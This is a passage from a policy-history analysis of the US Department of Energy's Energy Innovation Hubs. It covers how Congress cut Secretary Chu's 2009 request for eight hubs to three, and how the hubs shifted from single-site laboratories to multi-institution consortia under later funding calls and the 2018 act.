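The conferees took two months. Chu was still promoting his "Bell Lab-lets" in a speech on 23 September, a week before they finished, Physics Today reported. Ed Pastor, the Arizona Democrat who had submitted the House committee's report in July, presented the conference agreement on 30 September, according to the Congressional Record (2009). The House approved it the next day. The Senate set aside twenty minutes for debate and passed it on 15 October by 80 votes to 17 (Congressional Record, 2009). President Obama signed it on 28 October, four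 weeks into the fiscal year, as *Public Law 111-85*. The bill was worth $33.5 billion, according to AGC's *Senate Approves Energy and Water Appropriations Bill* (2009), a notice from a construction industry association. All eight hubs together would have been less than 1 per cent of that.

### The House committee's two complaints

House appropriators called the idea of the hubs "a promising concept" and agreed with much of the thinking behind it. In the same part of their report, they complained that DOE had not found the right balance between basic and applied research and had no comprehensive plan for passing inventions from its laboratories to industry. Chu had designed the hubs to deal with both problems.

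The House Appropriations Committee's first complaint was that another set of centres risked "adding confusion and redundancy". It thought that the Bioenergy Research Centers, the EFRCs and ARPA-E all resembled the hubs, because they too looked for transformative technologies through "high-risk, high-reward" research. The committee recognised that the programmes differed in size and in their mix of basic and applied work, but it found that their subjects overlapped. More than ten of the 46 EFRCs planned to work entirely or largely on batteries and energy storage, which was also the topic of a proposed hub.

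DOE had partly invited the comparison. Chu's slides for the May budget briefing, *DOE FY 2010 Budget*, presented the EFRCs, ARPA-E and the hubs one after another under one label, "breakthrough science".

The battery example was a good one. Ten EFRCs would together spend about as much each year as one or two hubs. The House bill also provided $77 million for energy storage research in DOE's vehicle programme and $15 million for storage on the electricity grid. Chu could reply that none of these programmes was responsible for taking a battery from a first experiment to something a company could make. He could add that a hub could hardly do this without covering some of the same science. But the committee could fairly have answered that DOE should first organise the battery research it already had.

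The committee gave no comparable example for the other seven topics. Elsewhere in its report, it did worry about "apparent overlap" among three existing carbon capture programmes, and a hub would have been a fourth. Redundancy is therefore a fairly convincing reason for refusing the battery hub, and perhaps the carbon capture hub, but it is less clear why it should have counted against the rest.

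The second complaint was that DOE had not explained how the hubs would work. The program offices had given inconsistent accounts of how they would choose sites, hire staff and measure progress. They also did not agree on whether a hub would have its own physical location or be "a virtual collection of researchers". DOE addressed location in its July paper, but the House had passed its bill five days earlier.

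This was probably the more damaging complaint, because it also made the first one harder to answer. A hub differed from a large EFRC mainly in its organisation, so an office that could not describe that organisation could not easily show that its hub was more than another research centre on a familiar subject.

The committee also had older reasons to doubt DOE's planning. It complained that the department had no working system for five-year budgets, and the hubs would need five-year awards. It doubted that DOE could recruit enough people for the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which was supposed to run two of the hubs. The office had carried about 100 vacancies since 2007 and was asking for 253 more posts. The committee blamed much of this on the past, and wrote that it would be "premature to be overly critical" of an administration that was still filling senior positions.

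### One hub and two reports

The House committee provided $35 million, the full first-year cost of one hub. It put the money in the Office of Science's budget for basic energy research but let Chu choose any of the eight topics, so in principle he could have used it to start a hub on the electricity grid or on buildings.

In return, the committee wanted two reports from DOE. The first, due within 60 days of the bill becoming law, was to set out the hub's research goals and milestones, and how DOE would choose a site and measure progress. The second, due by 1 April 2010, was to cover the site, the staff and progress towards those goals, and explain how DOE would consult industry and scientists about future topics. If DOE met the committee's concerns and showed progress with the first hub, the committee would reconsider the others.

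The second deadline was not very realistic. Obama signed the bill at the end of October, which would have left DOE five months to call for proposals, have scientists review them, choose a winner and start research. The committee may have wanted an early report mainly to help it write the next year's bill. But by April DOE could have reported on its planning and very little on whether a hub worked.

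The committee treated several other new proposals in much the same way:

- DOE asked for $115 million for a programme of energy education and training. The committee supported its aims but found that the request lacked detail and might duplicate the work of other agencies. It provided $7.5 million for a study.
- DOE asked for $30 million to restart production of plutonium-238, which powers some spacecraft. The committee supported the restart but found no clear plan for the money. It provided $10 million and asked for a plan within 90 days.
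- DOE's nuclear weapons agency asked for $30 million for a new programme of alliances with universities. The committee did not find the increase justified and provided nothing.

These cases suggest the committee was not especially hostile to the hubs. When it thought DOE had explained a new programme poorly, it tended to provide a fraction of the money and ask for a better plan. The hubs got 12.5 per cent of what Chu wanted, compared with 6.5 per cent for the education programme.

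### The Senate's hub-by-hub decisions

In the passages AIP quotes from its report, the Senate committee discussed each hub under the office that would pay for it and gave no general view of the hubs.

| Hub | Senate committee, 9 July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling and Simulation | Supported | $22 million |
| Fuels from Sunlight | Supported at $22 million, if DOE found other money for a separate project | $22 million |
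| Energy Efficient Building Systems Design | Supported at $22 million, on the same condition | $22 million |
| Extreme Materials | Refused, because DOE was ending an upgrade at Los Alamos | Nothing |
| Solar Electricity | Refused | Nothing |
| Grid Materials, Devices and Systems | Refused | Nothing |
| Carbon Capture and Storage | Refused | Nothing |
| Batteries and Energy Storage | Not mentioned | Nothing |

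The committee gave its clearest positive reason for the modelling hub. It believed advanced computing could play "a critical role" in developing new nuclear fuels and modelling how reactors perform.

The committee also gave a reason for refusing the other nuclear hub, on extreme materials. DOE's request had dropped an upgrade of LANSCE, the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center, where scientists use a particle accelerator to produce neutrons. The committee considered LANSCE the "best existing opportunity" for research on extreme materials and could not support a new centre while DOE was abandoning the upgrade. The objection was scientifically reasonable, since a hub would have needed somewhere to test its materials. It also put pressure on DOE to restore the upgrade.

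In its July paper, 13 days after the Senate report, DOE changed the hub's name to "nuclear fuel management", possibly to get around the objection. The final bill still left the hub out.

The money in the conditional offer for the other two hubs was to come from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy's facilities account, which pays for upgrades at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The Senate committee had put $44 million for a project into this account. If DOE could pay for that project another way, the committee would let it spend the $44 million on the sunlight and buildings hubs, at $22 million each.

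This is probably where the figure of $22 million came from. If so, the committee halved the $44 million that happened to be available instead of starting from DOE's estimate of what a hub would cost. The conferees then used the same figure for all three hubs, including the modelling hub, which did not depend on the $44 million.

The Senate report also contains a mistake. Under building technologies, the committee refused to fund the "Equipment Standards and Analysis Hub", but DOE had proposed no such hub. Equipment Standards and Analysis was an ordinary DOE programme on efficiency standards. DOE requested $35 million for it for 2010, the same as for a hub, which may be why the committee confused the two. Elsewhere in the report, the committee used the right name for the buildings hub and supported it conditionally. The mistake is consistent with the House committee's complaint that DOE had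 not made its plans clear, but it could also be simple carelessness.

Congress seems to have left out the battery hub without ever making a decision about it. In its pages on the Office of Science, the Senate Appropriations Committee discussed basic energy research in some detail, including the rules for grants to states that receive little research money, but did not mention any hub. The House committee had used batteries as its main example of redundancy. As a result, neither committee had explicitly supported the battery hub when the conference began.

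### Three hubs for $66 million

Chu received $66 million of the $280 million he had requested, or 24 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the number of hubs and the rest from the price of each:

- Eight hubs at $35 million: $280 million
- Three hubs at $35 million: $105 million, a cut of $175 million
- Three hubs at $22 million: $66 million, a further cut of $39 million

The smaller budget for each hub mattered more to the scientists than its share of the total cut suggests. A hub would get $22 million in its first year, less than the $25 million DOE thought it needed for research alone, excluding equipment and laboratory renovations.

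The conferees also moved the money out of the Office of Science, where the House had placed its one hub. The conference report from the U.S. Congress provides "no funds for an Energy Innovation Hub within the Office of Science". In November 2009, officials told an advisory committee that the office would still lead the sunlight hub, while the renewables office would lead the buildings hub and the nuclear office the modelling hub, according to minutes from the DOE Office of Science (2009). The first year's money for the sunlight hub therefore had to come from outside the budget of the office leading it. This makes sense if the conferees were following the Senate's plan, which would have paid for the sunlight hub from the renewables budget.

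The conference compromised on the amount of money, settling on $66 million, between the House's $35 million and Chu's $280 million. It funded the three hubs the Senate wanted. The House had named no favourites, so its negotiators had no particular hub to defend.

It is less clear why the Senate committee preferred these three. It explained its support for modelling but not its support for sunlight or buildings. Members of the congressional buildings caucus, an informal group with an interest in the subject, helped the buildings hub, though it is hard to tell how much difference they made. Most of the other topics may have had no similar group behind them. The sunlight hub may have benefited because the House had criticised the only other hub in the Office of Science, the one on batteries, but this is a guess.

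### Was there too little money?

A tight budget is an obvious explanation for the cut. The House committee gave DOE $26.9 billion, by its own count $1.5 billion less than the request, and $86 million, or 0.3 per cent, more than the year before. These figures leave out the stimulus, and appropriators may have felt that it had already given the department its increase. The committee listed more than $2.5 billion in cuts to the President's requests across the bill, and its $245 million cut to the hubs was about a tenth of that.

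The House committee refused seven hubs, but it gave most of the offices that had asked for them at least as much total funding as they had requested.

| Office | Hub money requested | Hub money in the House bill | Office's total compared with its request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | $70 million | $35 million | $1.9 million more |
| Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | $70 million | None | $68.6 million less |
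| Nuclear Energy | $70 million | None | $50.4 million more |
| Fossil Energy (research) | $35 million | None | The same |
| Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability | $35 million | None | The same |

The fossil energy budget shows most clearly where the money went. The committee cut $35 million from carbon sequestration, exactly the cost of the carbon capture hub. It then added $25.45 million for research on fuels, including hydrogen made from coal, and $9.55 million for projects that individual members had requested, which together also come to $35 million. In the electricity office, the committee refused the hub but nearly doubled spending on smart grid research compared with 2009. The nuclear office lost two hubs worth $70 million, but the committee raised its research budget to almost $70 million above the request, mostly for new reactor designs.

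The committee also moved money between departments. The same bill pays for the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and maintains dams, harbours and flood defences. House appropriators gave the Corps $416 million more than the President had requested. That increase would have covered the first year of all eight hubs, with $136 million left over. The final law reduced the increase to about $300 million.

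The flat budget therefore explains why every new programme had to compete with other spending, but it does not explain why the hubs lost. Congress had enough money for all eight hubs but preferred to spend it on extra reactor research, fuels from coal and work on harbours.

A related explanation is that appropriators were worried about later years. The stimulus had paid for ARPA-E's first $400 million and for part of the EFRCs. Once that money ran out, the ordinary budget would have had to cover the hubs' yearly costs just as DOE was asking Congress to continue the programmes that the stimulus had started. The House committee mentioned that the hubs could cost more than $2 billion over ten years but did not list this among its objections. The cost may have worried the committee more than it admitted, though there is little direct evidence for this.

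### Hydrogen, Yucca Mountain and Los Alamos

Congress had other disagreements with Chu in 2009. He wanted to end research on hydrogen as a fuel for cars. The administration also wanted to abandon Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the government had planned to bury nuclear waste and had already spent almost $10 billion. The cut could look like punishment for these disagreements.

House appropriators opposed him on both. They restored $40 million for hydrogen vehicles. On nuclear waste, they provided the $5 million the administration wanted for a commission on alternatives, on condition that it also consider Yucca Mountain. They found it "difficult to understand" how a scientific review could leave out what was arguably the most studied geology on the planet. They did not connect either dispute to the hubs, and they had little need to use the hubs as leverage when they could act on each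 issue directly.

Hydrogen did compete with the hubs for money. The $40 million for hydrogen vehicles was more than the price of a hub and came from the same office that had asked for the solar and buildings hubs. Some of the money that replaced the carbon capture hub also went to making hydrogen from coal. Congress's support for hydrogen therefore seems to have made the hubs harder to afford, but this does not show that anger over hydrogen led Congress to reject them.

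The Los Alamos upgrade is different, because the Senate committee itself gave it as the reason for refusing a hub. House appropriators also complained that DOE had dropped the upgrade without a clear analysis of the alternatives, and they demanded an explanation by the end of August. This dispute is probably why Chu lost one hub, but it cannot explain why he lost the other four.

### Local interests and party

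Members of Congress usually find it easier to support research when they know where the money will go. In 2009 they could still ask for earmarks, sums set aside in a spending bill for a named project, often in the member's own state or district. The conference report contains $76.9 million in earmarks in the Office of Science's budget alone, more than Congress gave to all three hubs. The conferees excluded the hubs from that same account. The earmarks include $4 million for cancer research equipment at Kansas University, $5 million for computing in North Dakota, and $300,000 to upgrade a science laboratory at a community college.

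Members of Congress could not have this kind of certainty about a hub. DOE planned to choose the winners by open competition after Congress had provided the money, so nobody knew which districts would benefit. There would also be few winners, since eight hubs could have had at most eight lead institutions. The 46 EFRCs, by comparison, involved 102 institutions in 36 states and the District of Columbia, according to the DOE Office of Science minutes. The hubs may therefore have had fewer committed supporters than their budget would suggest.

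However, local interests did not clearly decide which hubs survived. Argonne's bid to host the battery hub did not save it. Physics Today noted that one of the EFRCs already working on storage was at Argonne, so the laboratory's strength in the field also helped make the hub look redundant. Location clearly affected the decision only in the Los Alamos case, where it counted against a hub.

Party politics explains even less, because Democrats controlled both chambers and were cutting a Democratic President's request. The final Senate vote of 80 to 17 shows broad support for the bill as a whole, but little about what senators thought of the hubs.

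### Resistance or a trial first?

Physics Today described the final bill as a "blow" to Chu's vision. In July, AIP called the appropriators' reaction "muted". AIP also reported that Pastor called the hubs a "work in progress" in the House debate that month.

For the House, "a trial first" is the better description. Its committee paid the full price for one hub, asked for evidence and promised to look at the others again. It could easily have provided nothing, as it did for the weapons agency's university programme. Pastor's remark fits this description, because he treated the plan as unfinished, not as a bad idea. Appropriators sometimes soften a refusal with polite language, but here they also provided money and set conditions that DOE could meet.

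The Senate committee judged the hubs as separate projects, accepting some and rejecting others. Its decisions look less like a trial, because it did not ask for a first hub to prove the concept and, in the passages AIP quotes, did not offer to reconsider the hubs it refused. Chu had spread the hubs over five offices, so the committee could choose the topics it liked without taking a position on his larger aim of changing the department.

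"Resistance" is therefore too strong a word for Congress as a whole, though it fits the Senate's treatment of the extreme materials hub. The House committee's doubts about DOE's planning were well founded, and Chu could have reduced them by publishing the July paper in May. Better preparation might have won him more than one hub in the House bill, but it would not have settled the argument about Los Alamos and might not have persuaded members to give up money for reactors and harbours.

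The compromise was also a poorer test of Chu's idea than the House's offer. Congress spent $66 million to start three hubs, each with $13 million less than planned for its first year. For $4 million more, it could have funded two hubs in full and seen what they did with the equipment and staff that DOE thought they needed.

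## Were the hubs ever going to be single-site laboratories?

The hubs were only partly meant to be single-site laboratories. Chu wanted most of a hub's researchers to work in one place, and for a few months in 2009 DOE described the hubs that way. But DOE also wanted each hub to draw on several institutions. When it later asked for proposals for the buildings and battery hubs, it required a central location but did not say how many researchers had to work there. A spread-out consortium could meet those terms even if it looked little like the laboratory Chu had described.

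A consortium can also work in one building. The Joint BioEnergy Institute, the Bioenergy Research Center that Lawrence Berkeley led, rented laboratories in Emeryville, California, for researchers from several institutions. The number of institutions sharing an award and the number of sites where their researchers work are separate choices, although DOE often discussed them together.

### From "one building" to "many of the investigators"

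In July 2009, House appropriators complained that DOE's offices disagreed about whether a hub would have a physical location. DOE was already avoiding a firm commitment to a single site. AIP reproduced two exhibits that a DOE official had recently used to compare the hubs with the EFRCs. In one, the official wrote that a hub would have "ideally a central location", because it was important to bring together its intellectual leadership, a much smaller group than its whole staff. The other listed features that hubs and EFRCs would share, including a "multi-institutional team of researchers" under one lead institution.

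DOE was much firmer on 22 July, nine days after the House committee's report, and the timing suggests that it was answering the committee. In a chart quoted by AIP, DOE wrote that a hub's investigators would be "centrally located (one building)" and that having them together was a significant aspect of the design. The main text of the same paper is slightly looser, with researchers "working largely under one roof". Even in the chart, DOE allowed collaborators at other institutions to join a hub as partners. Together, the July statements describe a large core group in one building and a smaller group elsewhere.

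The firm wording lasted five months. On 22 December the Department of Energy (2009) opened the competition for the sunlight hub and described all three hubs as teams "ideally working under one roof". The word "largely", used in July, had indicated roughly how many of the researchers should be there, but "ideally" expressed only a preference, which a team could accept without following. DOE also encouraged applicants to form partnerships.

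By August 2010 the Department of Energy's website described the hubs as "multi-institutional" centres, each ideally with a central location "housing many of the investigators". A year earlier, the official's exhibit had used almost the same words for the EFRCs, whose lead institution was to be "home to many of the investigators". DOE's expectations about location were now no higher for a hub than they had been for the smaller EFRCs, which made it harder to answer the House committee's complaint about redundancy.

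The web page's date may be misleading. DOE still called the hubs "proposed" there, so it may have written parts of the text before it chose the first winners that spring and summer. In a table on the same page, DOE wrote that the lead institution "must" provide a central location. It only hoped that many of the researchers would use it.

### What applicants had to promise

DOE could describe the hubs loosely in an announcement, but a call for proposals set the terms on which teams competed. It issued the call for the buildings hub, the Department of Energy's *Energy Efficient Building Systems Regional Innovation Cluster Initiative*, on 8 February 2010. The call names three key elements of good management:

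- A clear lead institution, with strong scientific leadership, that provides a central location.
- A commitment to frequent virtual meetings and up-to-date technology, if the participants are more widely spread.
- "Most importantly", a plan for central research management throughout the hub.

DOE considered central control more important than having everyone in one place. It expected that a scientist-manager in one city could direct researchers in another, change their work quickly and make them feel part of one organisation. The Manhattan Project, whose laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos DOE had named as models, was some precedent for this. Each laboratory gathered its own people in one place, but the project had several sites under one command.

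In its 2012 call for the battery hub, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) put slightly more weight on the main site. It moved virtual meetings to the end of the list and asked for them only "when needed". Each team needed a "clearly defined central location", and its director had to be an employee of the lead institution or agree to become one. DOE also assumed the hub would have on-site staff who could train students and visitors.

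It still set no minimum for the main site. Applicants had to identify the "site or sites" of the hub's major activities, so DOE was prepared to consider more than one. The closest thing to a minimum was a requirement that the lead institution do more of the work, measured in dollars, than any other single member. If a proposal broke this rule, DOE would reject it without further review.

This rule allowed the lead a small share of the budget. In a team of 14 institutions with almost equal budgets, the lead would have needed only slightly more than one-fourteenth of the money, or about 7 per cent. A sensible team would not have split its budget so evenly, but the rule allowed it. The rule also applied to each institution's budget, not to where people worked, so a lead could have spent its share at two campuses, and a partner could have sent all its researchers to the main site.

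DOE also gave reviewers of the battery proposals a list of questions. Reviewers had to consider whether a team had a clear lead institution and whether it was committed to virtual meetings as needed. None of the questions was about the proportion of researchers at the main site. Reviewers could have credited a geographically compact team under a more general question about "synergy and cohesion", but they did not have to.

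The payment rules helped keep the partners separate. If a national laboratory joined another institution's team, DOE would pay it directly through the laboratory's existing contract rather than through the lead institution. The laboratory also needed written permission from its DOE contracting officer, who had to be satisfied that the hub would not harm its other work for the department. Its scientists could stay on its payroll and keep sharing its equipment. DOE wanted the hub's director to move people and money quickly, but under these rules some of both belonged to institutions the director did not run.

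### How the first five hubs were laid out

DOE chose teams for the modelling, sunlight and buildings hubs in 2010. It added a battery hub in late 2012 and, in early 2013, a hub on critical materials such as the rare-earth metals used in magnets.

| Hub | Lead institution | Main site or sites | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear modelling | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Three other national laboratories, three universities, three industry partners |
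| Fuels from sunlight | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Pasadena and Berkeley, California | Berkeley Lab, the SLAC accelerator laboratory, four University of California campuses |
| Buildings | Pennsylvania State University | Philadelphia Navy Yard and University Park, Pennsylvania | Universities, companies, national laboratories and regional development agencies |
| Batteries | Argonne National Laboratory | Argonne, near Chicago | Four other national laboratories, five universities, four private-sector partners |
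| Critical materials | Ames Laboratory | Ames, Iowa | Three other national laboratories, universities and companies |

The modelling hub was first. The Department of Energy's *Deputy Secretary Poneman Announces Team led by Oak Ridge National Lab Selected* (2010), dated 28 May, announced an award of up to $122 million over five years. The team called itself the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors. A fact sheet, the Department of Energy's *Energy Innovation Hub for Modeling and Simulation* (2011), lists its ten main members, including the Los Alamos and Idaho laboratories, MIT, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Route Fifty's *Scientists creating advanced computer simulation of nuclear reactor* (2010) reports that about a dozen more organisations in the United States and Europe were contributing.

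On paper this was one of the most scattered hubs, but it may also have been among the closest to DOE's July 2009 chart. According to *Energy innovation hubs to address materials needs*, many of the hub's members were going to work at the headquarters in Oak Ridge, while "real-time, virtual collaboration" would connect the partner sites. The plan was for a core group in one place with collaborators elsewhere. The hub's main product was software, so its distant members did not need to share a laboratory.

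The sunlight hub, the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis, departed further from the chart. It had two main sites, at Caltech and in Berkeley, about 350 miles apart. Nathan Lewis of Caltech directed the hub, and Peidong Yang, a chemist at Berkeley Lab and the University of California, led the Berkeley part, according to Berkeley Lab. *The Department of Energy's Energy Innovation Hubs* (2013), an audit by the department's Office of Inspector General, described the hub as "split between two locations". Each site could bring together a sizeable group, so the hub was closer to a pair of laboratories than to a loose network. But its chemists and materials scientists would have to build a working device, and that was the kind of work for which Chu most wanted people under one roof.

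The buildings hub, led by Penn State, also had two sites. The auditors visited it at the Navy Yard, a former naval shipyard in Philadelphia, and on Penn State's main campus in University Park, more than 150 miles away. The hub's recognisable centre was in Philadelphia.

The battery and critical materials hubs were more conventional, each with a national laboratory as its lead and main site, but both still had distant members. Argonne's partners in the battery hub included Berkeley Lab in California and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, although four of its five university partners were in Illinois. In the critical materials hub, Ames worked with national laboratories in Idaho, California and Tennessee.

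The share of staff at each main site is poorly documented. "Many" of the modelling hub's members could mean a large minority or nearly all of them. A list of partners does not show how many researchers each institution contributed, so the number of partners is a poor measure of how scattered a hub was. DOE's auditors described the sunlight hub as split, but not the modelling hub, even though the sunlight hub had fewer main partners.

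DOE has kept the consortium model for later hubs. In a call for new solar fuels research, the Department of Energy (2020) defined hubs as "integrated multidisciplinary, multi-institutional research teams" and offered up to $100 million over five years for one large hub or two smaller ones. It chose two, led by Caltech and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Together they could receive an average of $20 million a year, less than Chu had planned for one hub. The two new battery hubs DOE chose in 2024 are called the Energy Storage Research Alliance and the Aqueous Battery Consortium.

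### Why did the single site give way?

DOE gave no reason for changing its wording, so the causes have to be inferred from the timing and the rules. The most important cause was probably that DOE asked existing institutions to compete for the hubs as teams and gave them little time. It accepted proposals for the sunlight hub for 97 days, from 22 December 2009 to 29 March 2010, and applicants for the buildings hub had 87 days. DOE also wanted the hubs to begin work in 2010 and be fully running in 2011.

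Nobody could recruit a new research staff and move it to one city on that schedule. The practical way to win was to combine existing groups with good records. In the battery competition, each senior scientist had to sign a letter committing to the project for at least five years, and reviewers looked at the team's past results and its access to existing laboratories. A strong group across the country could improve a bid on all these points. Moving the group would have cost money and taken time without clearly improving the score.

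Scientists' reluctance to move probably also worked against single-site hubs. A hub offered five years of funding, with renewal uncertain, while many potential recruits already had permanent posts, students and equipment elsewhere. Yang, for example, had positions in a national laboratory and two university departments. If Caltech had insisted that everyone work in Pasadena, he might not have joined. But there is little direct evidence that researchers refused to move, and DOE's competitions seldom tested whether they would, because a team could include them without asking them to relocate.

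The ban on new construction is a weaker explanation than it first appears. DOE ruled out new buildings in the same July 2009 paper in which it promised "one building", so it evidently thought a hub could use an existing one. An ordinary laboratory building could hold the 70 or so researchers a hub could afford. The ban did make a single site harder to arrange if no partner in a team had enough spare space. Two partners with half a building each could then start sooner than one looking for a whole building.

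The cut in first-year funding made this problem worse. A hub could spend up to $10 million of its first-year money on space and equipment, and what remained was for research:

- Chu's plan: 35 − 10 = $25 million
- The first three hubs: 22 − 10 = $12 million
- The battery hub: 20 − 10 = $10 million

A hub that used its whole allowance to prepare a central site would have had less than half the research money Chu had planned for that year. Using partners' existing laboratories was cheaper. The cut to $22 million may therefore have encouraged teams to spread out, and perhaps encouraged DOE to drop "one building" in December. But the idea of a consortium was older than the cut. The official's exhibits, which used the word "ideally" and described multi-institutional teams, came more than two months before the conferees settled on the smaller sum.

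### The buildings hub and its region

The buildings hub had another reason to be a consortium. DOE made it the centre of a regional development pilot, which it ran with the Commerce, Labor and Education departments, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation. The pilot was open only to consortia, and the agencies wanted the winning region to create good jobs, train workers and increase its economic output, as well as design buildings that used less energy.

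Each consortium had to combine four applications, which would lead to separate awards:

| Source of money | Maximum award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | $122 million over five years | The hub's research |
| Economic Development Administration | $5 million over up to five years | Public works and economic development |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $1.5 million over three years | Help for manufacturers |
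| Small Business Administration | $1.2 million over four years | Help for small firms |

DOE provided about 94 per cent of the $129.7 million total, but the other agencies' aims affected the whole competition. Applicants had to describe their region's economy, its workforce and their plans to include underrepresented groups, and reviewers judged them on these subjects as well as their science.

This scheme explains why the buildings hub had so many kinds of partners, but it does not fully explain why the research had two sites. The other three applicants would provide services such as business advice, and one university could in principle have done all the research. The rules also favoured closeness in one respect, by requiring the consortium to work within a defined region where companies and research institutions shared suppliers and a labour market, although it could have partners outside.

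Other bidders responded to the rules with similar coalitions. Site Selection (2010), a magazine about where companies locate, describes a New England bid for a Center for Advanced Building Systems. The bid drew on universities, manufacturers, investors, development agencies and political leaders. An applicant who wanted a small Bell Labs for building research would have had to organise much the same coalition first.

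### Did Congress demand dispersal?

No record from the 2009 debate shows Congress demanding that DOE disperse the hubs. In the committee passages that AIP quotes, House appropriators asked whether a hub would have its own location, but did not ask for several locations. If anything, they seem to have expected a single site. They wanted DOE to report on "site selection" for the one hub they funded, and they described the Bioenergy Research Centers as putting researchers "under one roof". Senate appropriators discussed topics and money, and did not mention location. Pastor, who managed the bill in the House, told members he wanted the subcommittee to work with Chu as the idea developed, which was not a request for dispersal either.

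DOE may still have expected a consortium to please more members of Congress than a single laboratory would. The modelling hub's ten main member organisations had their headquarters in eight states. Seeking wider support would have been sensible, since DOE had to ask Congress for the hubs' money every year, and legislators could have told DOE privately that they preferred a consortium.

But the sunlight hub fits this explanation badly, because all seven of its named institutions were in California. The buildings hub's two main sites were also in a single state. A department choosing teams mainly to win votes would probably have spread them more widely. DOE also picked the winners after Congress had provided the first year's money, so their locations could have influenced only later votes. Political breadth may have been a welcome result of using consortia, but there is little evidence that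 it was the reason for them.

### Two other designs from 2009

Chu's plan had competition from people who wanted consortia from the start. That February, Brookings had proposed regional institutes that would each have a base but also serve the surrounding economy and exchange results with the others. Chu wanted to concentrate talent on a problem chosen in Washington, while Brookings put more weight on regions because it argued that companies near a research centre were well placed to use its results.

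The House passed something similar in June 2009 as part of a much larger climate bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act. The bill, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and created a market in emission permits. An early version provided for "clean energy innovation centers", run by consortia and intended partly to build up clusters of energy companies in their regions. By the time the House voted, the sponsors had renamed the centres Energy Innovation Hubs.

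In the summer of 2009, therefore, the same name referred to both Chu's laboratory, largely under one roof, and a regional consortium, which may have added to the confusion about what a hub was. The climate bill is also the best evidence that many House members were comfortable with consortia at the time. But the House passed it by only 219 votes to 212, in a vote about climate policy as a whole. The Senate never voted on it, so it did not bind DOE when the department designed its hubs.

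Chu's hubs were more like Bell Labs as laboratories, but the Waxman-Markey bill had an advantage in funding. It would have paid for its centres with a share of the emission permits, so they would not have depended entirely on yearly appropriations. This was closer to the charge on phone bills that supported Bell Labs than anything in DOE's request.

Parts of the design favoured by Brookings and the bill's sponsors survived alongside Chu's. The 2010 buildings competition had most of the features they wanted, including a consortium, a defined region and a duty to help local companies. DOE attached these features to a hub that it still described as having a central location and strong scientific management.

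### What is a hub in law?

Congress gave the hubs a detailed legal basis in September 2018, eight years after DOE started the first one. Under the *Department of Energy Research and Innovation Act* (2018), each hub that DOE funds must be a consortium of at least two qualifying institutions. These can be universities, government bodies, national laboratories, non-governmental organisations with relevant expertise or others that the Secretary considers suitable. The members must sign a binding agreement on how they will govern the hub, and the consortium must operate as a non-profit.

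The act also keeps a weak preference for a single site. If practicable, a hub is to do its work at "one centralized location". If the members will be in different places, their application must include a communications plan for close coordination. DOE had used nearly the same arrangement in 2010, when it asked for a central location and asked more dispersed teams to commit to virtual meetings.

| | DOE chart, July 2009 | Buildings call, 2010 | Battery call, 2012 | Act of 2018 |
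|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several institutions | Allowed | Required | Expected, but a single applicant not expressly excluded | Required, at least two |
| Location | "One building" | Central location from the lead | Central location, with more than one site possible | One location "if practicable" |
| If members are apart | Outside partners may join | Virtual meetings | Virtual meetings when needed | Communications plan |
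| New buildings | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed, except test beds |

Two other provisions favour using existing institutions over creating a laboratory. DOE must consider any existing facilities that a consortium offers, and a hub may not spend its award on new buildings. Congress allowed exceptions for renovations and test beds (installations for trying out a technology) if they are no larger than the research requires. A consortium cannot count a new building constructed with outside money towards its share of the hub's costs.

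The act also gives general support to regional research in a separate section on clean energy, where Congress expressed the view that a regional approach could connect local talent, institutions and industries. Congress did not apply this view to the hubs or require DOE to spread them among regions.

Congress therefore eventually required several institutions, but it has never required several sites. Under the 2018 act, a university and a national laboratory could qualify by putting all their researchers in one renovated building and agreeing to run it together. A national laboratory could not qualify alone, even if it already had everyone it needed on one campus, and Bell Labs would also have needed a partner.

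## Did Congress change its mind after the first three hubs?

Congress became willing to fund individual hubs but never accepted Chu's plan for eight. In 2012 it funded a battery hub, which it had left out in 2009, and a hub on critical materials, which had not been on the original list. It then did not fund a hub on electricity systems. After that, Congress and DOE mostly continued the existing hubs.

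### One hub at a time

DOE asked for much less in its 2011 request, seeking $107 million for four hubs, including $34 million to start the battery hub. That left about $24 million for each of the first three ((107 − 34) ÷ 3), close to the yearly amount Chu had first proposed.

AIP's *House Appropriators Question DOE’s Energy R&D Programs* (2010) describes a House appropriations hearing on the request on 18 March 2010. Pastor, who now chaired the subcommittee, still worried that the hubs, the EFRCs and ARPA-E were "redundant", and said that the differences had been "very unclear up to this point". Three DOE officials explained the differences at length, and Steven Koonin, the under secretary for science, insisted that DOE needed all the programmes. Pastor said his subcommittee backed the request, but that "obviously we need to make choices".

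Two Republicans raised problems that had little to do with the hubs' design. Rodney Frelinghuysen of New Jersey complained that the administration had cut half a billion dollars from its request for water projects, which the same bill pays for. Mike Simpson of Idaho pointed to DOE's changes of direction, such as its move away from the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a Bush administration programme on recycling nuclear fuel. He said this was "why you see reluctance" to pay for the original eight hubs.

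Simpson's remark is some evidence that DOE's cancelled programmes hurt the hubs in 2009, though he was one member of the minority party and spoke five months after the vote. His reasoning makes sense. If DOE dropped large programmes when the presidency changed hands, members could reasonably doubt that a hub with a five-year plan would outlast the Secretary who proposed it.

The battery hub did not start in 2011. For 2012, DOE asked for three new hubs and Congress funded two, on batteries and critical materials, at $20 million each. The battery hub began with $14 million less than DOE had wanted for it a year earlier.

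The overlap that House appropriators had complained about still existed by then, and the first three hubs had not been running long enough to prove much. The main change was that the request was smaller. Members who would not start eight hubs at once could more easily add two to an existing three. This was close to the gradual approach the House had offered in 2009, except that Congress did not wait for the first hubs to show results.

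### The electricity systems hub

For 2013, DOE asked for $136 million to run five hubs and add a sixth on electricity systems. The new hub would cost $20 million in its first year and belong to the electricity office, which had lost its grid hub in 2009. Hoffman (2012) presented the office's request to House appropriators in March 2012, which included the hub in $103 million for research and development.

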